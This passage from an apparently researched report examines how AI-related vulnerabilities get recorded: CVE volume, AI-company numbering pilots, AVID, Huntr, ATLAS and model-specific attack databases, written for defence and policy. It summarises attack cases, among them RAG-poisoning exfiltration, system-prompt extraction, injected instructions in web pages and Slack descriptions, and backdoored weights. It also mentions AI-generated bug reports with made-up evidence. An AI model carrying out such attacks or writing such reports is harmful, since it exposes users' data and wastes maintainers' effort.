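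Most of the acceleration came after the April forecast. Gamblin counted 18,247 new records by mid-April, an average of 174 a day. From then until 18 September, the average was about 310 a day. At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could enrich fewer than half of the 96,000 records.

By August, GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers since January, which Madison Ficorilli of GitHub believed was a record for any CNA in one year. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's team, said it was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than it had a year earlier. They gave these figures at two security conferences in Las Vegas that month (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

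Ficorilli also said that in the first four months of the year, maintainers received a stream of inaccurate AI-generated reports. The models then improved and most reports became valid, but the inaccurate ones became harder to spot. She said that maintainers sometimes find it easier to fix a plausible flaw than to check whether it is real. This can produce a CVE record for a flaw that nobody has confirmed.

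The catalogue contains only some of what AI tools find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models. Participating companies found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This is almost twice the number of CVE records that all CNAs published between January and mid-September. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the Glasswing figure comes from Anthropic's own survey of its partners, and companies can fix many flaws in private or unreleased code without needing a record. Still, the comparison suggests the catalogue could grow much more if a larger share of these findings reached a CNA.

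### The July forum

On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program held an online forum on vulnerabilities found with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), participants strongly agreed in polls that AI had increased their workload, but were divided on whether automation had reduced manual work. Researchers were generally positive, while open-source maintainers reported little relief.

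Some participants wrote that the number of reports had risen tenfold or more. They complained of duplicates, made-up evidence, and long, polished reports of flaws that turned out not to be security problems. Many also found AI useful for drafting records, reproducing flaws and analysing reports. A minority had noticed no meaningful change.

The polls are weak evidence of how common these experiences are. The participants had chosen to attend an event about AI and vulnerability reports, and the largest group, 31%, mainly evaluated reports, assigned identifiers or coordinated disclosure, which makes them the people most exposed to a rise in reports. Participants estimated their own workload, and there was no earlier poll for comparison. The organisers, Jay Jacobs and Bob Lord, asked people to answer from direct experience, called the polling a beta test and planned a broader survey.

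The forum covered all software, but several speakers discussed problems that affect AI libraries in particular. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools now find flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects, where it may be unclear which CNA is responsible. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said it is hard to connect a flaw in a library with the many products that contain it. She recommended adding package URLs, short strings that identify a package by its source and name, to each product's list of components and searching for those strings directly. The shop could then check whether a chatbot it had bought contained the faulty document library, if the supplier shared its list.

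### Whether more records mean more risk

In his forum talk, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin, by then at the security company Empirical Security, argued that CVE exists to give each flaw an identifier so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. He took the growing number of identifiers as a sign that more organisations are finding and documenting flaws, many of which would previously have gone unrecorded. He said that only a small share ever need urgent action, so he would measure progress by how many flaws attackers exploit and how quickly companies fix them. He also thought that talk of a "tsunami" leads managers and vendors to react badly.

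The argument is sound as far as risk goes. The flaw in the document library existed before anyone gave it a CVE number, and the shop is safer once it knows about the flaw. Two other speakers, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence and Ray Carney of the security company Tenable, made the related point that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use. AI models may also help attackers find flaws, but that danger would exist even if nobody kept records.

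A larger catalogue still means more work, because each new record can set off alerts at thousands of companies, and someone has to validate the report, write the record and release the fix. A company can ignore most records only if it can tell which ones matter, and that requires accurate information about versions, severity and exploitation status. NIST has cut back on some of this information as the number of records has grown. Katie Noble, who sits on the CVE Program's board, said in Las Vegas that she didn't think the program could keep up at this point. Cerkovnik expected it to find a way to scale, and also told security managers to be ready to argue that some flaws never need a patch, which is close to Gamblin's position.

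### AI companies as numbering authorities

The CVE Program has responded in part by giving OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. The two companies can now assign CVE identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software made by others. The rules are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*.

An AI company that assigns CVE identifiers has to meet requirements beyond the ordinary rules. It must have reproducible evidence, and a person must validate the finding. The record must include a complete weakness classification, a link to the product's repository or download, and the most useful version information available, such as ranges of released versions. These requirements would have prevented a record like Windsurf's if the version range was known. The company should also propose a fix where feasible,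 unless the maintainers don't want one, and it must not assign an identifier if the flaw matters only in an unsupported setup with no real security relevance.

Before assigning anything, the company has to check whose job it is. If OpenAI's model found the flaw in the shop's document library, OpenAI would go through these steps:

1. If the maintainers are a CNA, or another CNA's entry in the program's list names them directly, OpenAI may not assign an identifier.
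2. If the library's security policy names a different CNA, OpenAI has to work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
3. Otherwise, OpenAI contacts the maintainers and tells them they can choose any CNA. If no CNA has assigned an identifier and published a record after 72 hours, OpenAI may do both itself.

Three days is a short time for a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends, and the 72-hour rule doesn't itself require a fix to exist by then. Other parts of the pilot soften this by requiring the company to notify the maintainers of any flaw before going public and to avoid exposing users needlessly. For flaws of medium or high severity, the company must also follow a documented disclosure process. The ordinary rules also have a 72-hour limit, but it applies to a CNA's refusal to deal with a flaw that is already public.

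The pilot runs for an initial six months. The CVE Program will then review the results, the risks, the extra work and the value to people who use the records, and may extend, change or end the pilot. The companies had only recently joined as of August 2026, so the review is likely to fall in early 2027.

The human validation requirement applies to CVE records, not to every report an AI company sends. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed, model-generated reports to open-source projects that have opted in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers who opt in may hear about real flaws sooner, but they have to work out which reports are correct.

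## Databases built for AI flaws and their use in testing tools

The CVE list has no entries for attack techniques, and it is poorly suited to recording a jailbreak that works on several developers' models. Several organisations have built databases for these cases. The shop might find attacks in them that its red-teaming tool lacks, but that depends largely on what counts as one entry in each database.

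### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a CVE list for AI. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs it. Anyone can submit a failure report through a form for the AVID team to review, or propose an entry directly on GitHub.

AVID's *Database* has two kinds of entry. A report describes one occurrence of a flaw, with evidence, and has an identifier such as AVID-2026-R0055. A vulnerability is a recurring failure mode, such as AVID-2022-V001, which covers gender bias in BERT, an early language model. AVID's older documentation links that entry to two reports of the bias, measured in different contexts with different data.

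AVID uses the word "vulnerability" much more broadly than the CVE Program does. According to AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the term covers accidental failures such as demographic bias and poor-quality data. The database therefore has an entry for a security robot that ended up in a fountain, and a few relevant to LLM applications, such as a prompt injection that ran code on the maths application MathGPT.

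Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 public vulnerabilities in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. On 23 March 2026, AVID's own list had 39, with 12 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none newer. AVID has deliberately paused adding vulnerabilities for now. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so AVID accepts new submissions only as reports.

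The survey's other count is out of date. Krawczyk and colleagues found ten reports and described AVID's activity as not continuous. By 23 March, the report numbers for 2026 had reached 709, and the newest reports were six days old. AVID is clearly active again, but most of the growth comes from bulk imports of other people's data.

At least 240 of AVID's reports from 2026 are results from garak, NVIDIA's scanner, with a separate report for each test on each model. For example, AVID-2026-R0146 gives the result of garak's Morse code test on the model Kimi K2, and is one of 88 reports from scanning that model. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many different flaws AVID covers.

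At least 93 other AVID records are copies of CVE records. The first 58 date from September 2024 to April 2025, and AVID added them at least eight months after publication. It added 34 records within two months for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can use through chat apps. Most of the copied records describe ordinary software flaws such as missing permission checks. Only four of the 93 titles mention text injected into a model's prompt.

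Another 66 reports cover jailbreaks and prompt injections. Many probably come from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, since Majumdar lists 0DIN's jailbreak scans among AVID's sources. The reports' titles include the name of the tactic, such as "Fortune Cookie Simulator" or "Hex Recipe Book", and often have only the word "multiple" in place of specific models. AVID classes 54 of the 66 as measurements, which are backed by data and a metric, and the other 12 as issues, which are based on one or a few samples.

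### Huntr

Huntr paid researchers to find flaws in open-source software. Adam Nygate's company started it in 2020. Protect AI, a security company, bought it in 2023 and narrowed it to AI and machine learning. Huntr had become the world's fifth-largest CNA by 2023, according to Protect AI. Palo Alto Networks has owned Huntr since July 2025, and its *Get to know Adam Nygate* ranks Huntr among the ten largest contributors to the NVD since 2022. Both rankings come from Huntr's owners, but they suggest that it was an important source of records for AI components.

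Huntr has now stopped accepting reports on open-source software. It set 30 June 2026 as the last day for new reports and 31 July as the day it would lock the remaining reports. Any that it hadn't finished processing by then stay private. If one of them describes a real flaw in the shop's document library, the flaw could remain there without a public record unless the researcher or the maintainers report it elsewhere. Huntr advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub Security Advisories, which would add to GitHub's already record workload. Huntr's programme for flaws in model file formats, like the one involved in the PyTorch flaw, remained open.

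Huntr said the burden on maintainers was a major reason for the change. It now runs contests in which people attack AI agents in environments it controls, and it decides itself which attacks count. One contest, which closed on 14 September, allowed only human attackers and offered $15,000 for getting three agents to reveal the tools and secrets they were built to protect.

The contests may produce more prompt injections than the old programme did. But their targets aren't products that other companies have installed, so a successful attack doesn't identify a faulty version that anyone could look up. Palo Alto Networks intends Huntr to strengthen the defences in its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, whose customers may benefit most from what the contestants find.

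### Techniques and incidents

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the methods people use to attack AI systems and includes case studies. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. An entry describes a technique that may work on many products, such as poisoning a model's training data.

Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS better suited to day-to-day security work than AVID, because companies can integrate it directly into the threat feeds they already use. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) point out that ATLAS doesn't specify which LLM versions a technique works on or exactly how to carry out the attack. The two assessments are compatible, because ATLAS gives security teams shared names for the techniques they have seen, but a company can't tell from a technique's name whether its own assistant is vulnerable.

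The AI Incident Database records harm rather than methods. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it, and the public can submit cases for its editors to review. Each entry is an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and may have several news articles or other reports attached. Krawczyk and colleagues give totals of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, about four reports per incident.

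Each incident has a number, a title, a description, a date, the system involved, the organisation alleged to have deployed it and the people harmed. Other fields can classify the cause of the failure or the attacker's intent, but editors have left them empty for most incidents. The database covers far more than security flaws. One incident concerns a British widow who reportedly lost more than $600,000 to a fraudster using a deepfake of the actor Jason Momoa. The software may have had no flaw, since it could have produced exactly the video the fraudster wanted.

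Incidents can still help with threat modelling. If another retailer's assistant had given a customer's address to a stalker, the shop would have a reason to test for that, even if the articles never explained how the stalker obtained the address.

### What a record of model behaviour would need

Some databases tie an attack to a particular model. MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database* has an entry that lists the public model Falcon-40b-instruct as vulnerable to a jailbreak based on hypothetical questions. Anyone considering the model can look it up by name, much as they would a software library.

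Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel designed the LLM Vulnerability Database, a record format for attacks on models. Record 25 is an example.

| Field | Content of record 25 |
|---|---|
| Attack procedure | Phantom Exfiltration |
| Model version | Llama3-Instruct-8B |
| Tactic and technique, from ATLAS | Exfiltration via RAG poisoning (planting text where the retrieval step will find it) |
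| Category, from OWASP | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Tools and permissions | Access to an API, with permission to read and write |
| Impact | Confidentiality |
| Attack success rate | 64% |
| Severity | 4.0 out of 10, medium |

The record also has a short description and a link to the paper that reported the attack. The attack procedure, model version and technique together identify the record, so the same attack on another model gets a separate record with its own success rate. This format suits model behaviour better than a CVE record does, because an attack that works on one model may fail completely on another, as the Gray Swan competition showed.

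The tool fields are also useful because they show whether a model can only write text or can also send it somewhere. In record 30, the researchers got GPT-4o-mini to reveal its system prompt while the model had access to an outside service.

The format would need more fields before a reader could rely on the 64%. It has no field for the number of attempts, the test's system prompt, or the evaluator and its success threshold, all of which can change the rate substantially. A test date would also help, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name.

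If the LLM Vulnerability Database has no record of an attack on the shop's model, probably nobody has tested that attack on it. By contrast, a PyTorch release outside the affected range in a complete and accurate CVE record doesn't have that flaw. When Gandhi and colleagues published their paper, the LLM database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, little more than one each. The records came from three papers and the team's own attacks.

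The researchers used the database in ATAG, a program that maps how an attack could spread through an application with several AI agents. The user lists the agents, the model behind each one and the connections between them. ATAG looks up the models in the database and applies fixed rules. One rule marks an agent as open to prompt injection if it takes input from users, its model has a matching record and it doesn't sanitise its input.

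In one case study, three agents plan a holiday. An attacker gets an instruction into the user's request that makes the second agent visit a malicious website. Hidden text on the site recommends a restaurant at a location the attacker has chosen, and the third agent adds it to the itinerary. ATAG calculates the risk of each step in such a chain roughly as follows:

risk of a step = risk of the previous step × attack success rate × weight of the rule

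With weights of 1 and success rates of 64% and 50%, a two-step attack would have a risk of 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.32. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that success rates from someone else's tests apply to this application.

A more serious problem is that the input rule no longer applies if the shop records in ATAG that its assistant sanitises input, so that attack path disappears from the map. Adaptive attacks have beaten many published filters, so the missing path could be misleading. The case studies show that ATAG can represent attacks the researchers had already designed, which is much easier than finding unknown ones.

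### Matching records to installed software

Testing tools can use these databases to check whether a company has a known faulty component or to find attacks to try on its application. The table shows what each database can contribute. It uses Sightline, a feed that Protect AI built on Huntr's reports, to represent Huntr's old programme.

| Database | One entry describes | Use for matching | Use for writing tests |
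|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | One occurrence of a failure | Copies of CVE records only | Jailbreak reports name a tactic to try |
| Sightline | One flaw in AI software | By component | Ready-made tests for known flaws |
| MITRE ATLAS | One attack technique | None | Suggests a method |
| AI Incident Database | One alleged harm or near-harm | None | Suggests a harm to test for |
| AI Risk Database | One risk in a public model | By model name | Names an attack to try on that model |
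| LLM Vulnerability Database | One attack and technique on one model version | By model version | Links to a paper describing the attack |

Sightline supplied its records in OSV's format, so customers could load them into existing tools. They could also combine the feed with a list of the components in their AI applications, which another Protect AI product compiled. Paying customers learned about fixed flaws an average of 31 days before the public, according to Protect AI. Before Palo Alto Networks bought the company, Protect AI's *Detect, assess, and remediate vulnerabilities in your AI supply chain* reported 165 flaws identified in 90 days and 56 that weren't yet public, which a scanner using only public feeds couldn't have matched.

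Huntr no longer accepts reports on open-source software, so Sightline has lost its main source of records. A company that still pays for the Sightline feed, or for a successor, should ask where new records come from and how many of them are missing from OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database.

Matching fails when a component isn't on the company's list, for example because a developer set up a model server for an experiment and forgot about it. Protect AI therefore also used Nuclei, an open-source scanner that sends requests to running servers and checks the replies for signs of a known flaw. Nuclei could find the forgotten server if it could reach it and someone had written a template, a short file specifying what to send and what to look for. Neither method would detect that the shop's assistant follows instructions in a customer's email.

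Security tools also need these checks. Four of the CVE records copied into AVID concern picklescan, a program that looks for malicious code in model files. One, CVE-2025-1945, describes an altered file that crashes picklescan but not PyTorch. A company using an affected version could be downloading models from strangers, believing that picklescan will catch the dangerous ones.

### Turning published attacks into tests

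Most documented links between red-teaming tools and these databases send results from the tool to the database. Dora and Majumdar describe in *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan* how users of Giskard, one of the scanners in Fujitsu's 2024 study, can export their findings as AVID reports. AVID's software can turn results from garak and Inspect AI, a framework for evaluating models, into AVID reports. It can also import CVE records from the NVD and case studies from ATLAS.

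The garak results in AVID give garak's users no new attacks, because the scanner already contains every test that produced them. The reports could still help a company that is choosing a model and wants to see earlier results before running its own scan. However, AVID includes results from Misleading and MalwareGen, two categories in which garak's default evaluators did very badly in the 2026 Fujitsu test. If those evaluators produced AVID's results, the results in these categories could be badly wrong.

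Wei and colleagues' attack program and one of Promptfoo's plugins both start from published attacks. Such tests can show that an application is vulnerable to an attack as published, but passing them doesn't show that it would resist a reworded version.

The shop could use AVID's jailbreak reports in the same way, but many of their titles refer to chemistry or sexual images, so it would have to adapt the tactics to requests for customers' addresses. Some reports would add little. For example, AVID-2026-R0120 describes a "Morse Code Businessman", but Promptfoo already has a strategy for encoding requests in Morse code, so the businessman role may be the only addition.

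The details a tester needs are often in a researcher's article, as they were for EchoLeak. AVID now has an AI agent that reads a web page and drafts a structured report. Majumdar introduced the agent because early contributors found AVID's long form tedious. It could also make published attacks easier to turn into tests, if someone checks the draft against the article.

Even a short record can give a tester enough to work from if it shows where the malicious text entered the application. CVE-2026-24764, one of the OpenClaw flaws in AVID, let an attacker run code by putting instructions in a Slack channel's description. A scanner can use the record only to warn companies that have an affected version of OpenClaw. The shop doesn't use OpenClaw, but its tester could still plant instructions in similar places that the shop's own assistant reads, such as the delivery note on an order or the name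 on a customer's account. Chat-window tests would probably miss those fields, because the assistant reads them only when it looks up an order.

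## Which AI flaws should receive a CVE record

OpenClaw's prompt-injection flaw has a CVE record because it was in one product with version numbers. A jailbreak that works on several developers' models isn't tied to a single product, and security specialists disagree about whether it should have a CVE record. Some would limit CVE to software, while others would extend it to corrupted models and datasets or build a separate system for the flaws it leaves out. One practical way to compare these positions is to ask whether readers could tell from a record that the flaw affects them and what to do about it.

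### Keeping CVE for software

NVIDIA argues that CVE exists to track separate, fixable weaknesses. For any record proposed for a model, it would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA believes the answer to both questions is almost always no.

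NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts secret data from a database piece by piece. The database answers every query correctly, and the fault lies in the application that let a stranger send the queries. Similarly, an attacker can copy a model by sending it many questions and recording the answers, or work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. NVIDIA would address these attacks by limiting queries, monitoring them or returning less detail, all of which change the surrounding system.

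*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes CVE-2019-20634 as the first CVE issued for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. The security company Proofpoint's system returned the model's exact output, so an attacker needed far fewer queries to copy the model. Proofpoint fixed the problem by limiting the information the system returned.

NVIDIA's first question is not decisive, because faulty software also runs exactly as written. PyTorch's restricted loading mode was flawed because it allowed something its documentation had ruled out, and model developers also claim that their models will refuse certain requests. Cattell and Ghosh also use the SQL comparison, but they count SQL injection as a flaw in the database if the query gets past the database's own permissions. By that reasoning, a jailbreak is a flaw in the model if the developer had said the model would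 refuse the request. The second question is a stronger objection to model records, because an identifier is of little use to people who can't act on it.

NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it benefits if models rarely get CVE records. But it also makes software for running models, and its rule would assign more of the records to that software.

### The CVE Program's AI Working Group

The CVE Program's AI Working Group grew out of informal meetings after a vulnerability conference in 2024. In August, board members requested a charter and asked whether they should have voted on the group's creation (CVE Program, 2024). By December the group had 30 members. That month, one board member warned that without clear rules, outside organisations might decide the scope of CVE for AI (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024).

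The working group then ran a survey on which specific cases should get an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) from January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was also trying to agree on terms, including the difference between a model and a system. Someone who uses "model" to mean all of ChatGPT will attribute more flaws to models than someone who means only the file of trained weights.

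The group then drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program (2025) planned a review of the first draft for May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. Such a tag would make records like EchoLeak's easier to find.

The board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October 2025. It covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, which are flaws in how software loads saved models. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day, the working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. This largely agrees with NVIDIA, although "most" allows exceptions. Board members wanted precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

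When the guidance is unclear, the outcome can depend on which organisation handles the report. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a dispute in which a vendor with CNA status decided that a reported problem wasn't a vulnerability. A second CNA disagreed on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Board members clarified that the 72-hour period for assigning an identifier starts when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives, so a disagreement over whether an AI flaw qualifies could last much longer than three days.

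### Extending CVE to corrupted models and datasets

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE Program should cover malicious components, such as a model with a hidden backdoor or a dataset that an attacker has poisoned. The program has so far recorded vulnerabilities in products but not malicious components, an omission that Palo Alto Networks calls a blind spot. A backdoored model may behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, so a company could use it for a long time without noticing the backdoor.

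Its main argument for using CVE is speed. Companies already have scanners, severity scores and procedures built around CVE records, whereas the creators of a new system would have to persuade each company to adopt it. *No CVE No Problem*, by Zafran, another security company, adds that AI flaws take longer to fix once found because they lack identifiers.

Palo Alto Networks also supports an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre would pass information about threats between critical industries in the United States, such as energy and banking. The plan encourages using existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities. An AI-ISAC could circulate a warning about a new jailbreak without first settling whether it was a vulnerability or which versions it affected. However, a shop outside the critical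 industries might never receive the warning.

NVIDIA accepts that deliberately backdoored weights may deserve a CVE record, so its position is closer to that of Palo Alto Networks than it first appears. However, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from would often deal with the problem better. The two companies disagree about whether CVE should cover malicious components in general, including datasets.

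Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI and could benefit if customers had more kinds of AI threat to look for. So could HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models and announced in December 2023 that it had become a CNA (HiddenLayer, 2023). This doesn't make either company wrong, but both have a commercial reason to prefer a broad definition, while model developers have a reason to prefer a narrow one.

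### A separate system for other harms

Cattell and Ghosh think AI needs its own version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the supplier before publishing it. Their version, coordinated flaw disclosure, would cover bias and other harms as well as security.

Machine-learning systems are expected to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is therefore almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the developer should update the training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more valuable. Some single errors are still unacceptable, such as Google's image software labelling a Black person as a gorilla.

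To separate flaws from ordinary mistakes, Cattell and Ghosh would have each supplier publish a card that describes the complete system. The card would state the system's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, which would exclude known problems that the supplier has no plan or ability to fix within a year. One of their examples is a malware detector with a stated target of missing no more than 10% of malicious files. Ten missed files alone would not prove a flaw, but a report of 160 misses in a random sample of 1,000 malicious files would be convincing, because a detector that met its target would miss more than 120 only about 2% of the time.

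A report would go through these steps:

1. The researcher submits sample inputs and the outputs that the system shouldn't have produced.
2. The supplier checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour conflicts with the card.
3. If the supplier rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the researcher isn't allowed to see.
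4. If the supplier or the panel accepts the report, the disclosure system keeps the samples and tests them again from time to time, since a later model may bring the problem back.

The shop could promise on its card that the assistant never gives one customer's details to another. A single transcript of the assistant doing so would then be enough to show a flaw. But the supplier writes the card, so it could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and Ghosh say the card for one of Mistral's base models, which developers are meant to build into other systems, is too sparse for their process. They acknowledge that the scheme would need standards for such cards.

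Supporters of a separate system can point to the kinds of harm that people report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) analysed about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database that involved companies whose disclosure policies mention AI flaws. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the entries and misinformation for 15%. Few of these incidents would meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Both percentages may be inflated, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and companies can fix security flaws without journalists hearing about them.

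### Four test cases

The table applies the practical test to four flaws, assuming that each has a complete and accurate CVE record.

| Flaw | Can readers tell whether it affects them? | Can they tell what to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in one installed product | Yes, from the version number | Yes, upgrade |
| Jailbreak that works on many models | Only by testing their own application | Partly; filters and tighter permissions may help |
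| Backdoored weight file | Yes, for exact copies | Yes, stop using the file |
| Hosted service that the provider has repaired | Roughly, if the record gives dates | There is nothing to install, but they can look for past leaks |

The prompt injection is the easiest case, and every position would allow a record like GitLab's. The record still has to describe a flaw with a real effect. Cattell and Ghosh point out that a product may be open to prompt injection in theory but designed so that it can do no harm. When they wrote their paper, Microsoft's bounty programme excluded prompt injections unless the attacker could get privileged information from other users. The GitLab flaw would meet a similar condition because it exposed the contents of a private issue.

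A CVE record is a poor fit for the jailbreak. Cattell and Ghosh describe flaws of this kind as common to all models of a similar type and possibly unsolvable with current technology. Ten developers' models don't share the same faulty code, so the CVE Program's ordinary rule would suggest ten identifiers, and perhaps none would have a fixed version. Coordinated flaw disclosure would be more useful because the stored samples would show whether the latest model still failed. Zafran's point about shared identifiers has some merit, but MITRE ATLAS can provide a common name for the technique without implying that a particular product needs a patch.

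A backdoored weight file is close to an ordinary software component, so a CVE record could name the file and its source and advise users to delete it. NVIDIA says developers can remove malicious code from a model file by converting the file to a safer format, but a backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion and may also survive further training. The record would need to list known derivatives, because someone who had downloaded an altered copy under another name might otherwise find no match.

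Poisoned datasets are a harder case, because a company that uses a finished model often doesn't know what its developer trained it on. Cattell and Ghosh note that developers have established tools for listing software components but none for tracking datasets, which also change over time. If the shop read that a dataset was poisoned, it would have to ask its model provider whether the warning mattered.

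Microsoft began publishing CVE records for flaws in hosted services in June 2024, and Google had followed by December, although these services seem to fail the test because customers have nothing to install. The CVE Program's board calls such records "no action" CVEs. A customer who learns from a record that an assistant could leak emails between January and May can search its logs for that period, warn the people affected and reconsider what the assistant may read. Researchers can also use the record to study a flaw they can no longer reproduce once the provider has repaired the service.

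These benefits depend on what the provider discloses. If a record contains only the provider's assurance that everything has been fixed, with no dates or description of the attack, customers have little to investigate. Board members also worried that CNAs might misunderstand what the new approach required of them. Records for hosted services add to an already crowded catalogue, although software can filter them out if the provider tags them as such.

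It is therefore reasonable to issue CVE records for the backdoored file and the installed product, and for repaired services when the record contains enough detail to investigate. The jailbreak needs a different kind of record.

### OpenAI's policy

Companies make many of these decisions themselves, because a supplier that is a CNA normally decides first on flaws in its own products. OpenAI (2025) published its policy on 20 November 2025. It will generally assign a CVE identifier to a security flaw in software it distributes, including a flaw that users must act to fix. The flaw must be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations, purely informational findings and fixes that only add an extra layer of protection don't qualify.

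OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, which the company asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also generally won't reserve a CVE identifier for a flaw on its own servers. The policy applies to flaws discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes, so OpenAI does not commit to publishing those its own staff find in routine work.

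OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of qualifying flaws within three business days. It often reserves a CVE identifier once it has confirmed the flaw, then keeps the identifier and the details private until a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place.

Under OpenAI's policy, a prompt injection in a coding program that customers install could get a CVE record if its effect were serious enough, but a jailbreak of the model behind the program would not. The difference from Microsoft is clearest for hosted services. Microsoft published a record for EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, but OpenAI probably would not publish one for a similar flaw in ChatGPT that it repaired on its own servers, although the word "generally" in its policy allows exceptions. Customers who compare the two companies by counting CVE records could easily conclude that the more open company is less secure.

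### What other AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied an earlier step, whether AI companies accept reports of these flaws. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

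The results varied by type of company. About half of the model providers mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

The researchers then counted which AI flaws the policies included and excluded. The table shows six of the categories.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
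|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report these results as acceptance rates of 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking. The rates cover only the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection and the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking, not all 264 companies, so changes to a few policies could shift either rate considerably. The difference is still consistent with the reasons companies gave. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies described excluded behaviour as expected, hard to reproduce or without measurable effect on security.

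Companies were most willing to accept a flaw when the policy described the security failure it caused, such as access to another customer's data. This suggests that many treat AI security as ordinary security, much as NVIDIA recommends. Piao and colleagues doubt that this explains why most companies don't mention AI. They think it's more likely that those companies haven't considered the question yet. Only seven companies explicitly refused all reports of AI flaws.

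A company may also accept a report without publishing a CVE record. Anthropic, for example, has paid for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, but a bounty doesn't require a CVE identifier. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor's policy didn't mention them, but the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its coding agent. The study therefore shows what researchers could expect based on a company's policy, but the company may treat their report differently.

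The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and some companies will have changed theirs since. Gartner's lists also leave out most businesses that add a chatbot to an existing service, as the shop did. A preliminary check by Piao and colleagues suggested that such businesses' policies didn't yet mention AI flaws. A customer who discovered that the shop's assistant gave out other people's addresses might therefore be able to report it only to the ordinary complaints department.

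## What studies of published records have found

Several groups of researchers and security companies have searched the published records for AI flaws, and most found familiar kinds of software defect. Their totals differ, from 13 "AI vulnerabilities" in one company's list for 2025 to 2,130 in another's, mainly because they define the term differently.

### Mostly ordinary software flaws

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) is the broadest academic search, covering about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Because there were too many records to read, Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort them, in which one agent can criticize another's label. About 1,340 records (1.05%) described traditional flaws in software for building or running AI, and about 670 (0.52%) described attacks on the AI itself. The remaining 98.4% were unrelated to AI.

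These shares are so small that they depend heavily on how accurately the records were sorted. Wrongly putting one in 200 ordinary records into the category for attacks on AI would add about 640 false entries, almost as many as the category contains. The 2:1 ratio between the two AI categories is therefore only a rough guide. Maugeri also sorted the attacks by NIST's list of attack types and found few records of some types, although more such records have appeared since 2024.

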